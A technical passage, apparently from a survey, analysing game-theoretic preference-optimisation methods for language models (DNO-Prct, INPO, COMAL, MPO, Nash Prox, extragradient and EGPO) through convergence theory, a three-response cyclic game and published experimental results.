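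Hard labels also make the choice of pairs matter more. In the theoretical DNO loss, each soft target is correct for its own pair, so the proportions of the pairs don't matter if the network can match every target. With hard labels, the proportions affect which policy training produces. The teacher's response also changes the opponent. Each student response is compared with four others from the student and one from the teacher, so a fifth of its opponents come from outside the current policy. Data look-back adds comparisons with earlier opponents.

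### The best and worst of five

In their language-model experiments, Liu and colleagues use a stricter filter adapted from Zhang and colleagues' work on INPO. The policy generates five responses to each prompt, and a preference model picks the best and the worst for training. No responses come from a stronger model.

This selection breaks the independent sampling that INPO's proof depends on. Suppose the judge ranks five samples from the three-response game by their true win rates, with c first and a last. Under independent sampling, c and a make up 19 per cent of the pairs with two different responses. After selection they make up 55 per cent, because most groups of five contain both. Selection also changes the label, because c always wins under this ranking even though a beats c 80 per cent of the time in a direct comparison.

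With no pull towards the reference policy, minimising INPO's loss on the selected pairs raises the log-odds of c over b by 0.36η and of b over a by 0.21η. The ranking is correct, but these increases are two and three times those of the exact step, respectively. Selection therefore lengthens the step and, because the two factors differ, changes its direction.

Best-and-worst pairs are better suited to imitating best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and returns the best one. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) analyses the case in which each response has a score, ties are negligible and the higher score always wins. Best-of-n then beats a single sample n/(n + 1) of the time, at a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 5, the win rate is 83 per cent and the divergence is 0.81. No other policy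 with the same divergence has a win rate even one percentage point higher than best-of-n's.

Gui and colleagues also calculate the average gap between the log-ratios of the best and worst samples under the best-of-n policy. It is (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), or 8.3 for n = 5. INPO's target gap of 100 is twelve times as large. Liu and colleagues used step sizes of 500 and 10, which give target gaps of 250 and 5. The targets of 100 and 250 therefore require a much more extreme change than always returning the best of five samples. Even a target of 8.3 would not reproduce best-of-five exactly, because it fixes only the average gap.

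### The original results

Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Over three rounds, its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.8 to 22.6 per cent. In another experiment, with six rounds and ten times as many prompts, the win rate reached 33.1 per cent.

The direct evidence for filtering comes from a smaller test that compared two models trained with DPO, one on all 63,000 pairs in an existing dataset and the other on the 42,000 with a clear margin. The model trained on the filtered data had a win rate of 11.6 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for the other. With 805 test prompts, this 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points if we treat the evaluations as independent, so the result is only suggestive.

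The rules for choosing winners made a larger difference. When Rosset and colleagues always labelled the teacher's response the winner, the uncorrected win rate after three rounds was 16.1 per cent, compared with 25.0 for DNO-Prct. Keeping only the pairs the teacher had won gave 19.2 per cent. By the third round, the student's response beat the teacher's in 64 per cent of the new pairs. The first rule reverses the result of such pairs, and the second discards them.

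Rosset and colleagues also pooled the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them and trained the initial model on them for one epoch. The win rate was about 18 per cent, which suggests that training in successive rounds contributed something beyond the data. On MT-Bench, however, the pooled version scored 7.70, higher than the 7.48 from training in rounds.

The gains had side effects. The student's average response grew from 162 words to 671 after the first round, then shrank to 361 after the second. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 63.5 to 54.2 per cent over the three rounds, although the average score across six reasoning benchmarks rose slightly.

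### An independent re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues published their study in 2026 but ran the experiments in 2024. They applied three rounds of DNO-Prct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, with GPT-4o as both the teacher and the judge of training responses. They kept the two-point margin except when a student response beat the teacher's, in which case they lowered it to one point. The win rates below are length-controlled and measured against GPT-4o.

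| Model | Measure | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| | Average length in characters | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B | Win rate | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| | Average length in characters | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |

Both models improved in every round and finished well ahead of offline DPO, which reached 37.0 per cent with Llama and 7.1 with Mistral. The tuned Llama model also scored above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which won 41.4 per cent of its comparisons under the same protocol. But Mistral's responses became more than five times as long, and Tsai and colleagues did not validate AlpacaEval's statistical length correction for such long answers. The judge was instructed to reward concise responses, but the rating step did not explicitly control for length.

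A three-round run took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs. Roughly half the calls generated the teacher's responses and the rest rated the candidates. When Llama 3.1 70B Instruct replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the Llama student kept 62 per cent of its gain. The Mistral student kept 82 per cent of its gain when Mistral Large was the judge. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher responses in those runs, so the results show only that an open-weight model can do the rating.

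### Which parts of the procedure matter

Tsai and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the procedure for Llama, in a configuration separate from the main run. The opponent was again GPT-4o.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
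| Teacher always labelled the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No data look-back | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the score by 6 to 10 points after length correction. The version without look-back started from a different checkpoint and scored 9.9 points below a matched run with look-back. Most of the differences in the table nearly disappear without length correction. The full procedure also produced the longest responses, so its advantage depends heavily on how well the correction works.

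Each figure comes from a single training run. The full procedure scored 45.3 per cent in the main run and 43.9 per cent in the ablation configuration. A third pipeline with the same two-point margin, but limited to 2,000 updates per round, scored 37.7 per cent. This is about six points below the ablation run, a gap as large as some of the effects in the table. The limit on updates or other differences in implementation may explain the gap, but with only one run per figure, it could also be due to chance.

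Win rates varied little with the number of student responses sampled per prompt, ranging from 43.9 to 46.0 per cent with one, three, five or seven samples. With one sample, every pair contains a teacher response and a student response, which gives almost no information about how a response would do against the student's other answers. This version still scored 44.9 per cent, slightly more than with five samples. If DNO-Prct worked mainly by estimating win rates against the current policy, we would expect extra samples to help. However, the number of training pairs changed along with the number of samples, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the extra samples.

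When Tsai and colleagues raised the rating margin from one point to five, the win rate changed by at most 2.4 points, even though the number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. This suggests that the margin matters little within this range. They did not include a run without filtering, so their results cannot show whether filtering helps.

### Equilibrium or distillation

Rosset and colleagues suggest that a carefully designed form of iterative DPO could approach the Nash equilibrium of any preferences. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary iterative DPO on the three-response game and found that it jumped between policies that each produced one response almost every time. DNO-Prct might cycle less abruptly, because it ranks responses by rating and stops after one epoch. If it did reach "always c", though, all five student samples would be identical, and only a teacher response or an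 old pair could provide a winner and a loser.

A rising win rate against GPT-4o cannot show that a policy is approaching equilibrium. In the three-response game, the policy "always c" beats the starting policy more often than the equilibrium policy does, but it is far easier to exploit. Testing for equilibrium would require searching for policies that beat the trained student. Neither study reports such a search, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the method handles cyclic preferences.

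Distillation, in which a student learns from a stronger model's outputs or judgements, is a simpler explanation for much of the evidence. Without teacher responses, Llama's length-controlled gain over its starting model fell from 12.2 points to 5.3, and that training still used GPT-4o's ratings. In the main runs, GPT-4o wrote the winning response in 23 to 67 per cent of each round's new pairs. GPT-4o was also the benchmark judge and the opponent in these comparisons.

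This overlap could inflate the scores. Tsai and colleagues cite research that found an average bias score of about 24 per cent when the judge had also generated a student's training data, compared with 3 to 9 per cent when the two models only belonged to the same family. Those figures come from other experiments and can't be used to correct the scores in this one. Still, some of the measured improvement may come from answers that resemble GPT-4o's more closely, not from better answers.

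Copying the teacher's text cannot explain all of the gains. In Rosset and colleagues' experiments, further supervised training on preferred responses from GPT-4 Turbo raised the length-controlled win rate by less than one point. In Tsai and colleagues' third round with Llama, a student response was the winner in 72 per cent of the new pairs, and restricting training to the teacher's wins lowered the score. Liu and colleagues used no teacher responses, and one round of DPO on the best and worst of five responses raised Llama 3 8B's AlpacaEval score from 25.0 to 48.6, although its score on a coding benchmark fell from 79.2 to 65.6. The student can therefore learn from contrasts among its own responses when a separate preference model ranks them.

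The simplest interpretation is that DNO-Prct distils a strong model's preferences, using some of that model's text as examples, and that fresh student responses make the distillation more effective. Tsai and colleagues proposed but did not run a control that would help measure how much the fresh responses contribute. The control is to train the initial model with offline DPO on the first round's pairs alone, for as many updates as the three-round version receives.

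## Solving the proximal-point step approximately

The regression methods approximate a mirror-descent step, but in an unregularised game even exact mirror-descent steps do not make the last policy converge to the equilibrium. Exact proximal-point steps do, but each one requires solving a whole game. Several recent methods solve each game only approximately before moving to the next, and rely on the errors staying small enough not to matter.

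### Repeated updates on the three-response game

Liu and colleagues ran the main regression methods on the three-response game with enough samples per update to make sampling error negligible. Any failure to converge therefore comes from the update rule, not from noise or a network that cannot represent the target.

Iterated IPO, which uses the previous policy as the reference in each round, is then exact mirror descent, and it circles the equilibrium. With the step size Liu and colleagues used, η = 0.3, each circuit near the equilibrium takes about 100 updates and is about 22 per cent wider than the one before. SPPO behaves almost identically, because its constant η/2 differs from log Z by only about 0.0004 at this step size.

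Iterated DPO moves faster, which produces the jumps between near-certain answers mentioned earlier. Liu and colleagues suggest that after each jump the next round's data favour whichever response beats the current one. The DPO loss also produces larger steps for the same η. If the policy writes almost only b, one round of iterated IPO multiplies the odds of c over b by 1.13, because IPO fits the win-rate margin of 0.4. One round of iterated DPO multiplies them by 1.93, because DPO fits the preference's log-odds of 2.2.

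INPO, run at τ = 0.1, converges, but only to the regularised equilibrium. A smaller τ would bring this equilibrium closer to the true one but slow convergence. At τ = 0.01, the guaranteed reduction in KL divergence is about 0.01 per cent per update, so halving the divergence could take 6,900 updates.

### Moving the anchor

The alternative is to keep a fairly strong pull and change the policy it pulls towards, called the anchor. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm), does this with two nested loops. The inner loop holds the anchor πₜ fixed and uses a game in which each player is penalised, with weight α, for moving away from it. INPO can approximately solve this game with πₜ as the reference policy and α in place of τ. After several INPO updates, the outer loop makes the resulting policy the new anchor, and the inner loop starts again. Nothing pulls the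 policy back to the original model, so COMAL is designed to approach the equilibrium of the unregularised game.

In the three-response game with α = 0.1, an exact first round of COMAL ends at the same point as INPO, about (0.275, 0.280, 0.445), because the starting policy is the anchor. INPO would stay there, but COMAL resets the anchor, and its next exact round ends at about (0.359, 0.239, 0.402). The KL divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.122 at the start to 0.021, 0.004 and 0.0008 after the first, second and third rounds.

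COMAL's behavior depends on how often it resets the anchor. It is INPO if the anchor never moves and becomes iterated IPO if the anchor moves after every update. In the second case, the anchor always equals the current policy, so the penalty for leaving it merges with the ordinary step-size penalty. Liu and colleagues reset the anchor every 25 updates for 200 rounds, and the equilibrium gap fell to roughly 10⁻¹¹.

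Those 25 updates solve the inner game only roughly. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium, they cut the policy's distance from the inner solution by about half. Each round still removes an eighth of the distance to the true equilibrium, so 200 rounds shrink that distance by a factor of about 10¹¹ or 10¹². With only ten updates per round, the policy drifts very slowly away from the equilibrium in the same approximation.

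The GRPO training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a similar schedule outside preference games. Liu and colleagues point out that it replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Replacing the reward with a win rate would turn that procedure into a version of COMAL.

### The frozen opponent in Magnetic Preference Optimization

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), which Wang and colleagues developed independently at about the same time, also resets its anchor at fixed intervals. Its theory rests on magnetic mirror descent, a form of regularised mirror descent in which the anchor is called the magnet. Instead of fitting a regression loss, MPO takes policy-gradient steps on

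win rate − α KL(π ‖ anchor) − KL(π ‖ πₖ)/η,

where πₖ is the policy from the previous update. In the experiments, each update consists of four gradient steps.

The convergence theorem assumes that the opponent changes along with the policy, but in the published algorithm the opponent's responses come from the anchor, which Wang and colleagues replace at each reset. Using one frozen network for both roles saves memory. However, the policy then trains against a fixed opponent between resets, so the inner loop approaches a regularised best response to the anchor rather than the equilibrium of the inner game.

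Suppose every update within a round were exact. The policy would always have the form

π(y) ∝ anchor(y) exp(s P(y ≻ anchor)),

with s rising from zero towards 1/α as the round goes on. This is a mirror-descent step of size s from the anchor. In the three-response game, every mirror-descent step away from the equilibrium increases the KL divergence from it, so no choice of round length would make this version converge. At α = 0.2, the value in Wang and colleagues' safety experiments, a completed round is a mirror-descent step with η = 5. Close to the equilibrium, it would increase the distance by about 45 per cent. Drawing the opponent's responses from the current policy would restore the game that the theorem describes, and would need no extra network.

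### How accurate the inner solution must be

Each inner error can push the policy away from the equilibrium, and COMAL has no fixed reference to pull it back. Liu and colleagues therefore require the errors to shrink. Their Theorem 3 guarantees that the last policy converges to an equilibrium if, in round t, the KL divergence from the exact inner solution to the policy that the inner loop returns is at most

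c²/(9t⁴).

A sentence just before the theorem gives the tolerance as c/(3t²), but the proof uses the stricter value above. The proof shows that an inner error of ε adds at most 3√ε/c to the KL divergence from the equilibrium. With the stricter tolerance, round t adds at most 1/t², and the total over all rounds is less than 2.

The fourth power adds few updates, because mirror descent shrinks the inner error exponentially and the number of updates needed grows only with log t. The main obstacle is the constant c. It equals p exp(−(D + 2)/p), where p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium policy and D is the number of responses times log(1/q), with q the smallest probability in the initial policy. In the three-response game, p is 3/11 and q is 0.2, so c is about 4 × 10⁻¹² and the tolerance in the first round is about 10⁻²⁴. At the guaranteed rate for mirror descent, reaching that tolerance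 would take about 5,300 updates, more than Liu and colleagues used in their whole run. For a language model with 10⁵¹¹ possible responses, p is at most 10⁻⁵¹¹, and the tolerance is far too small to be practically meaningful.

The theorem is valuable because it shows that convergence does not require exact solutions, but it gives no useful stopping rule. The three-response run, in which the inner games were only half solved, shows that much larger errors can be harmless. Liu and colleagues also do not prove a convergence rate for the outer loop, and they think a rate that holds for every game is unlikely.

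They say their method has an advantage over MPO because it tolerates approximate solutions, while MPO needs exact ones. Wang and colleagues' main theorem does require exact solutions, since its proof lets the inner loop become infinitely long. But an appendix to the MPO paper contains a theorem for approximate solutions, in which the duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds. Its proof assumes a smooth penalty and uses squared distance between policies. The KL penalty is not smooth where probabilities approach zero, so this theorem does not cover the algorithm that Wang and colleagues ran on language models.

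Tiapkin and colleagues have an easier problem, because they keep the fixed reference policy and seek the regularised equilibrium. The pull towards the reference wears away old errors, and a constant inner accuracy is enough. With π* as the regularised equilibrium, the contraction rate and error term given earlier combine into one bound after k outer steps:

KL(π* ‖ πₖ) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π₀)/(1 + τ/(2α))ᵏ + 2ε/τ².

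(They write β for τ and β/η for α.) Every outer step shrinks the first term but not the second, so the total cannot fall below the second term.

A response's net value is its win rate against the new policy π minus two penalties, τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and α log(π(y)/πₖ(y)), where πₖ is the previous policy. At the exact solution, all responses have the same net value. For one prompt, ε is the square of half the difference between the largest and smallest net values. A floor of 0.01 at τ = 0.1 requires ε = 0.00005, so all net values must lie within 1.4 percentage points of each other. At τ = 0.01, they must lie within 0.14 points. This condition applies even to responses that training never samples.

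### Choosing alpha

The bound quantifies the trade-off between long outer steps and easy inner games. If α = 10τ, each outer step divides the first term of the bound by 1.05, so halving it takes about 14 steps. If α = τ, each step divides it by 1.5, and halving it takes fewer than two. But the inner game is easier when its total penalty, τ + α, is larger, and this penalty is 11τ in the first case and 2τ in the second.

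The guaranteed rate for regularised mirror descent gives a rough estimate of how many updates the inner games need. If τ = 0.1 and each inner loop must reduce its KL divergence a hundredfold, the loop takes about 11 updates when α = 1 and about 120 when α = 0.1. Halving the outer term then takes about 150 updates in total at α = 1 and 210 at α = 0.1, so the choice of α affects the total less than it affects the number of outer steps. These figures are upper bounds, and convergence can be faster. Near the regularised equilibrium of the three-response game, exact outer steps at α = 1 halve the divergence in about three steps instead of the bound's 14, and a single step at α = 0.1 removes 88 per cent of it.

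By the same kind of bound, plain regularised mirror descent with no second anchor needs about 70 updates to halve the divergence, so these bounds show no saving from the extra loop when updates are exact. The loop's purpose is to stabilise gradient training. In the inner game, the full τ + α counts towards the minimum penalty in Tiapkin and colleagues' theorem for self-play gradients. That minimum is 1.22 for a three-response softmax table, so a model trained at τ = 0.1 would need α of at least 1.12.

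Tiapkin and colleagues call the combined method PP-SPG, for proximal point with self-play policy gradients. They prove that the number of comparisons it needs grows with the desired accuracy in the same way as for self-play gradients alone, but their result holds for any τ up to 1, with no minimum. The other assumptions about the network still apply.

### Nash Prox and the moving-average anchor

Nash Prox is the version of PP-SPG that Tiapkin and colleagues use in practice. It has two anchors, the fixed reference policy with weight τ and a slowly changing copy of the policy with weight α. Define

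ℓ(y) = [τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + α log(π(y)/π_anchor(y))]/(τ + α).

For each pair of responses sampled from the current policy, training minimises

[ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) − (p − 1/2)/(τ + α)]²,

where p is the judge's verdict or an estimated preference probability. This is the Online IPO loss with a total penalty of τ + α and a geometric mixture of the two anchors as the reference. Unlike Nash-MD, the method never generates text from its mixture. Training only has to evaluate the probability of finished responses under each frozen network, which is cheap.

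PP-SPG would copy the policy's weights to the anchor at the end of each inner loop. Nash Prox instead moves the anchor slightly after every gradient step:

new anchor weights = (1 − κ) × old anchor weights + κ × current policy weights.

A small κ makes the anchor move slowly, and 1/κ takes the place of the number of inner steps per round. Developers do not need to decide when an inner game is finished, but they still have to choose κ. The convergence proof covers an inner loop followed by a reset, but not the moving average.

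We can compare the two ways of moving an anchor in the three-response game. The table below shows the average change in distance to the equilibrium per update, calculated from a linear approximation for policies already close to the equilibrium. It uses exact mirror-descent updates with η = 0.3, α = 0.1 and no fixed reference, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

| Updates between resets, or 1/κ | Anchor reset | Moving-average anchor |
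|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20% | +0.20% |
| 10 | about 0 | −0.36% |
| 25 | −0.53% | −1.6% |
| 50 | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| 100 | −0.81% | −0.83% |

Both methods work when the anchor moves slowly enough, and their best convergence rates are similar. The moving average slows down less when the anchor moves too soon, and at 25 updates it converges three times as fast as resetting. This comparison may not carry over to a deep network, where averaged weights correspond less closely to past policies than they do in a table.

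Tiapkin and colleagues found it helpful to slow the anchor during training by setting κ = 1/(ct + 1) at step t. With c = 0.3, the anchor averages over roughly the last 30 steps at step 100 and the last 300 at step 1,000. They equate 1/c with the number of outer rounds, about three here. But counting one round for every 1/κ steps gives about 19 rounds by step 1,000, and the total continues to rise slowly.

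### COMAL on language models

Liu and colleagues tested COMAL on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had fine-tuned on example answers. They split the instructions in the UltraFeedback dataset into six parts of about 10,000 and used one part per update. COMAL reset its anchor every six updates, after a full pass through the instructions, and every iterative method ran for 18 updates. A run took about 100 hours on eight A6000 GPUs, and the methods used amounts of compute within a few per cent of one another.

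The preference oracle averaged the probabilities from two Bradley–Terry reward models, so preference cycles were possible in principle. The same oracle judged the final comparisons on the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2-1.5B for 42 updates with a different preference model. The table gives COMAL's win rate against each competing method.

| Rival | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
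|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% | 74.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 78.6% | 79.5% | 70.6% |
| IPO, one pass | 78.4% | 78.6% | 68.8% |
| Iterated IPO, 1/η = 0.002 | 60.2% | 56.9% | 55.9% |
| INPO, 1/η = 0.002 | 64.2% | 57.9% | 51.3% |
| Iterated IPO, 1/η = 0.1 | 63.0% | – | – |
| INPO, 1/η = 0.1 (0.01 for Qwen2-1.5B) | 86.1% | – | 55.2% |

On Llama, iterated IPO and INPO performed best at 1/η = 0.002 but deteriorated rapidly after the sixth update. Liu and colleagues suspect that this model, which had already been through extensive post-training, is easy to damage. Both methods were stable only when 1/η was raised to about 0.1, and the resulting policies were weaker, especially for INPO. The comparisons above use the best checkpoint of each unstable method and the last checkpoint of COMAL, which if anything favours the unstable methods.

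COMAL's settings changed partway through training on Llama, though. For the first six updates it was identical to INPO at 1/η = 0.002. At the point where INPO collapsed, Liu and colleagues moved the anchor and raised 1/η to 0.1. The theory permits this, because an exact outer step brings the policy closer to the equilibrium for any α. But we cannot tell from the experiment whether the new anchor or the smaller step prevented the collapse. A run of INPO with the same change in 1/η and the original anchor would have helped to separate the two effects.

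The Qwen2.5-7B results give a cleaner comparison because all the methods kept 1/η at 0.002, none collapsed, and COMAL differed from INPO only in moving its anchor. COMAL's 57.9 per cent win rate against INPO is about four and a half standard errors above 50 per cent, though the standard error covers only the sampling of test instructions, not the variation between training runs. The improvement is smaller than on Llama, but it is the best evidence in these experiments that moving the anchor helps.

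On Qwen2-1.5B, COMAL's main advantage was stability. With each method at its best checkpoint, COMAL beat INPO only 51.3 per cent of the time, a margin within sampling error. At the last checkpoints, it won 56.8 per cent of the time. COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass through the instructions, while INPO began to decline after the fifth and iterated IPO fell behind after the first, as its responses grew rapidly longer. Liu and colleagues moved the anchor when they saw INPO level off, and they also raised 1/η from 0.002 to 0.01.

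None of the runs meets the conditions of the theory. Liu and colleagues set ηα to 1/3, so α was about 0.0007 at 1/η = 0.002. With that α, their theorem for the inner loop caps η at 0.0013, but they used 500. At 1/η = 0.1, η was still about 150 times the cap for that setting. As with INPO on its own, the learning rate and the single pass over the data must have limited each update much more than η did. The training pairs were also the best and worst of five responses, which by itself changes the INPO update.

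The trained policies may not have encountered any preference cycles. On Llama, the published win rates put all the policies in one consistent order, with COMAL first, followed by iterated IPO, INPO and the single-pass methods. COMAL may have succeeded simply because it allows longer training without damage, which would be useful even if a single score could represent every preference. However, COMAL beat the starting model slightly less often than iterated IPO did (90.4 against 94.2 per cent), although it beat iterated IPO directly. This fits the game-theoretic account, in which a policy close to equilibrium should be hard to beat but need not win by the largest margin against a weak opponent.

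COMAL's lead was smaller or absent when the judge had no part in training. When GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of a fixed opponent, COMAL on Llama scored 53.5 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 51.6 for INPO and 50.6 for iterated IPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 41.3 per cent, behind iterated IPO at 43.8. With Qwen2.5-7B, iterated IPO was slightly ahead on both benchmarks. Liu and colleagues reply that Arena-Hard measures success against one opponent, which is not COMAL's objective. This is fair, but their own comparisons used the oracle that had supplied the training labels, so part of COMAL's lead in those comparisons could reflect a closer fit to that oracle.

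Dropping the fixed reference did not noticeably harm other abilities. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the Llama model scored 77.0 per cent before COMAL and 77.5 after it, while the other methods lowered the score to between 71.5 and 74.0.

### MPO on language models

Wang and colleagues first applied MPO to safety training with Gemma-2B. They split the prompts into three rounds and scored responses with a separate cost model, where lower values mean safer text. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average cost fell from 6.37 before training to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 after the three rounds. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play lowered it only to −4.18. GPT-4o preferred the final model to the starting one in 79.5 per cent of comparisons and the starting one in 9.6 per cent, with the rest tied. The model trained without self-play won 30.1 per cent, lost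 15.7 per cent and tied the rest.

In the most relevant ablation, keeping the reference policy fixed throughout training performed clearly worse than resetting it. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularised equilibrium. But a fixed reference also limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, and moving further was enough to score better here. Safety is close to a single scale, as they stress, so ordinary reward maximisation with a moving reference could well show the same pattern. The result supports resetting the reference but does not show that the policy approached the equilibrium of a cyclic game.

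The implementation of the penalty also mattered. A variant called MPO-RT subtracts the penalty for leaving the anchor from the reward, which in theory is equivalent to including it in the loss. After three rounds, the variant's cost was −4.81, compared with −11.38 for MPO. The penalty weight was 0.02 for the variant and 0.2 for MPO, which may explain some of the gap. Replacing the KL loss with clipping also lowered performance.

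In a broader test, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 30,000 prompts over four rounds. MPO outperformed PPO and iterative DPO on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult benchmark questions. On the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, MPO raised the model's average score only from 33.2 to 34.0. These experiments do not compare MPO with INPO, iterated IPO or any other method for general preferences, so they provide little evidence of the value of its approximation.

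### Nash Prox in experiments

Tiapkin and colleagues began with an artificial problem in which they could measure exploitability directly. The prompt is a random matrix, the policy chooses one of a finite set of actions, and the preferences come from a formula that no Bradley–Terry model can reproduce. They averaged each method's results over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox, with α = 10τ and c = 0.3, reached a lower regularised exploitability than Online IPO, Online DPO, Nash-MD and EGPO, an extragradient method. Online DPO diverged, and exploitability sometimes rose during training for each of the other baselines.

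Setting α = 10τ is a cautious choice that makes the inner game easier to solve but the outer steps shorter. The good results at this setting suggest that, with a neural network and sampled preferences, an easy inner game matters more than long outer steps.

In their language-model experiment, Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on example answers and then used each method to train small adapters (sets of added weights). A two-billion-parameter model judged the training pairs, and the much larger Gemma-3-27B judged the final comparisons on held-out prompts.

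| Nash Prox against | Win rate | 99.9% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.3% | ±1.0 points |
| Online IPO | 56.3% | ±1.7 points |
| Online DPO | 53.4% | ±1.7 points |

Using a separate judge makes these results less vulnerable to overfitting than COMAL's main comparisons. However, the intervals account only for variation in the test comparisons, and variation between training runs could be larger. Tiapkin and colleagues identify the second anchor as the main difference in implementation between Nash Prox and Online IPO, so the 56.3 per cent figure is the more direct evidence for that anchor.

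Online DPO beat Online IPO 52.8 per cent of the time on the language model, although it diverged on the artificial problem. We would expect a method built on the Bradley–Terry model to do badly if strong cycles dominated the judge's preferences, so this result suggests that cycles were weak or rare in these data, or that training ended before they had much effect.

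## Replacing one implicit step with two explicit ones

COMAL and Nash Prox approximate each proximal-point step with many small updates. Another approximation uses only two and takes less computation. In the three-response game, repeated substitution solved the proximal-point equation. Tiapkin and colleagues explain that Mirror Prox, which Nemirovski introduced in 2004, stops after two substitutions. The closely related extragradient method does the same, and optimistic methods get a similar result with one new set of win rates per update. All of these methods predict the opponent's next policy, then take the real step from the old policy against that prediction.

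### The two half-steps

Write π̂ₜ for the predicted policy. With no pull to the reference policy, an extragradient update is

π̂ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)),

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π̂ₜ)).

The prediction π̂ₜ is an ordinary mirror-descent step from πₜ. The real step also starts from πₜ, but it uses win rates against π̂ₜ. If the method simply took two ordinary steps in a row, the second would start from π̂ₜ.

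In the three-response game with η = 1, the prediction is (0.178, 0.478, 0.343). Responses a, b and c win 0.412, 0.434 and 0.638 of their comparisons against it, rather than the 0.39, 0.46 and 0.64 they win against the starting policy. These differences are small, but they reverse the drift away from the equilibrium.

| Update from the starting policy | Sets of win rates | Probabilities of a, b, c | Exploitability | KL from the equilibrium |
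|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.200, 0.500, 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.122 |
| Two mirror-descent steps, η = 1 | 2 | 0.162, 0.445, 0.392 | 0.129 | 0.132 |
| Two mirror-descent steps, η = 1/2 | 2 | 0.180, 0.476, 0.344 | 0.137 | 0.124 |
| One extragradient update, η = 1 | 2 | 0.184, 0.470, 0.346 | 0.133 | 0.117 |
| One exact proximal-point step, α = 1 | – | 0.185, 0.471, 0.344 | 0.133 | 0.117 |

The reversal follows from the formula for the drift. In this game, an update changes the KL divergence from the equilibrium by log Z − η/2. For small η, log Z is about η times the average win rate of πₜ against the opponent in the exponent, plus η²v/2, where v is the variance of the win rates. In a mirror-descent step the opponent is πₜ itself, so the average win rate is one half and the divergence grows by about η²v/2. In the real step of an extragradient update the opponent is π̂ₜ, against which πₜ has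 an average win rate of about 1/2 − ηv, so the divergence shrinks by about η²v/2. With v = 0.0091, the predicted change is 0.0046 in each direction, very close to the exact values.

The two-step approximation fails when the steps are too long. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium, an extragradient update with η = 1 removes 4.2 per cent of the KL divergence, the same as an exact proximal-point step. The reduction peaks at 25 per cent when η = 3.4, and beyond η = 4.8 the update moves the policy away from the equilibrium. Exact proximal-point steps converge at any length. Very short extragradient steps also converge, but slowly. At η = 0.1, an update removes only 0.04 per cent of the divergence.

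### Reusing the previous feedback

An extragradient update needs win rates against both πₜ and π̂ₜ. Optimistic methods skip the first set and make the prediction with the win rates from the previous update:

π̂ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π̂ₜ₋₁)),

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π̂ₜ)).

Eliminating πₜ shows how each prediction leads to the next:

π̂ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π̂ₜ(y) exp(η[2P(y ≻ π̂ₜ) − P(y ≻ π̂ₜ₋₁)]).

The bracket extrapolates. If a response's win rate has just risen by 0.02, the method acts as though it will rise by another 0.02.

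In the three-response game, the first update is the same as before because there is no earlier feedback. For the second, the optimistic method reuses the win rates 0.412, 0.434 and 0.638, while fresh ones would be 0.416, 0.435 and 0.633. After two updates, the KL divergence from the equilibrium is 0.112 with the optimistic method, which used three sets of win rates, and 0.113 with extragradient, which used four. However, the optimistic method needs shorter steps, and near the equilibrium it converges only for η below about 2.8.

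### EGPO's loss and its sampling requirement

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) applies the two half-steps to the regularised game, so both start from the geometric mixture of πₜ and π_ref instead of from πₜ alone. Its main practical contribution is a way to take each half-step without an inner loop.

Let h(y, y′) again be the log-ratio of y to the reference policy minus that of y′. For a fixed opponent μ, EGPO uses the average of

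[h(y, y′) − (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ))/τ]²

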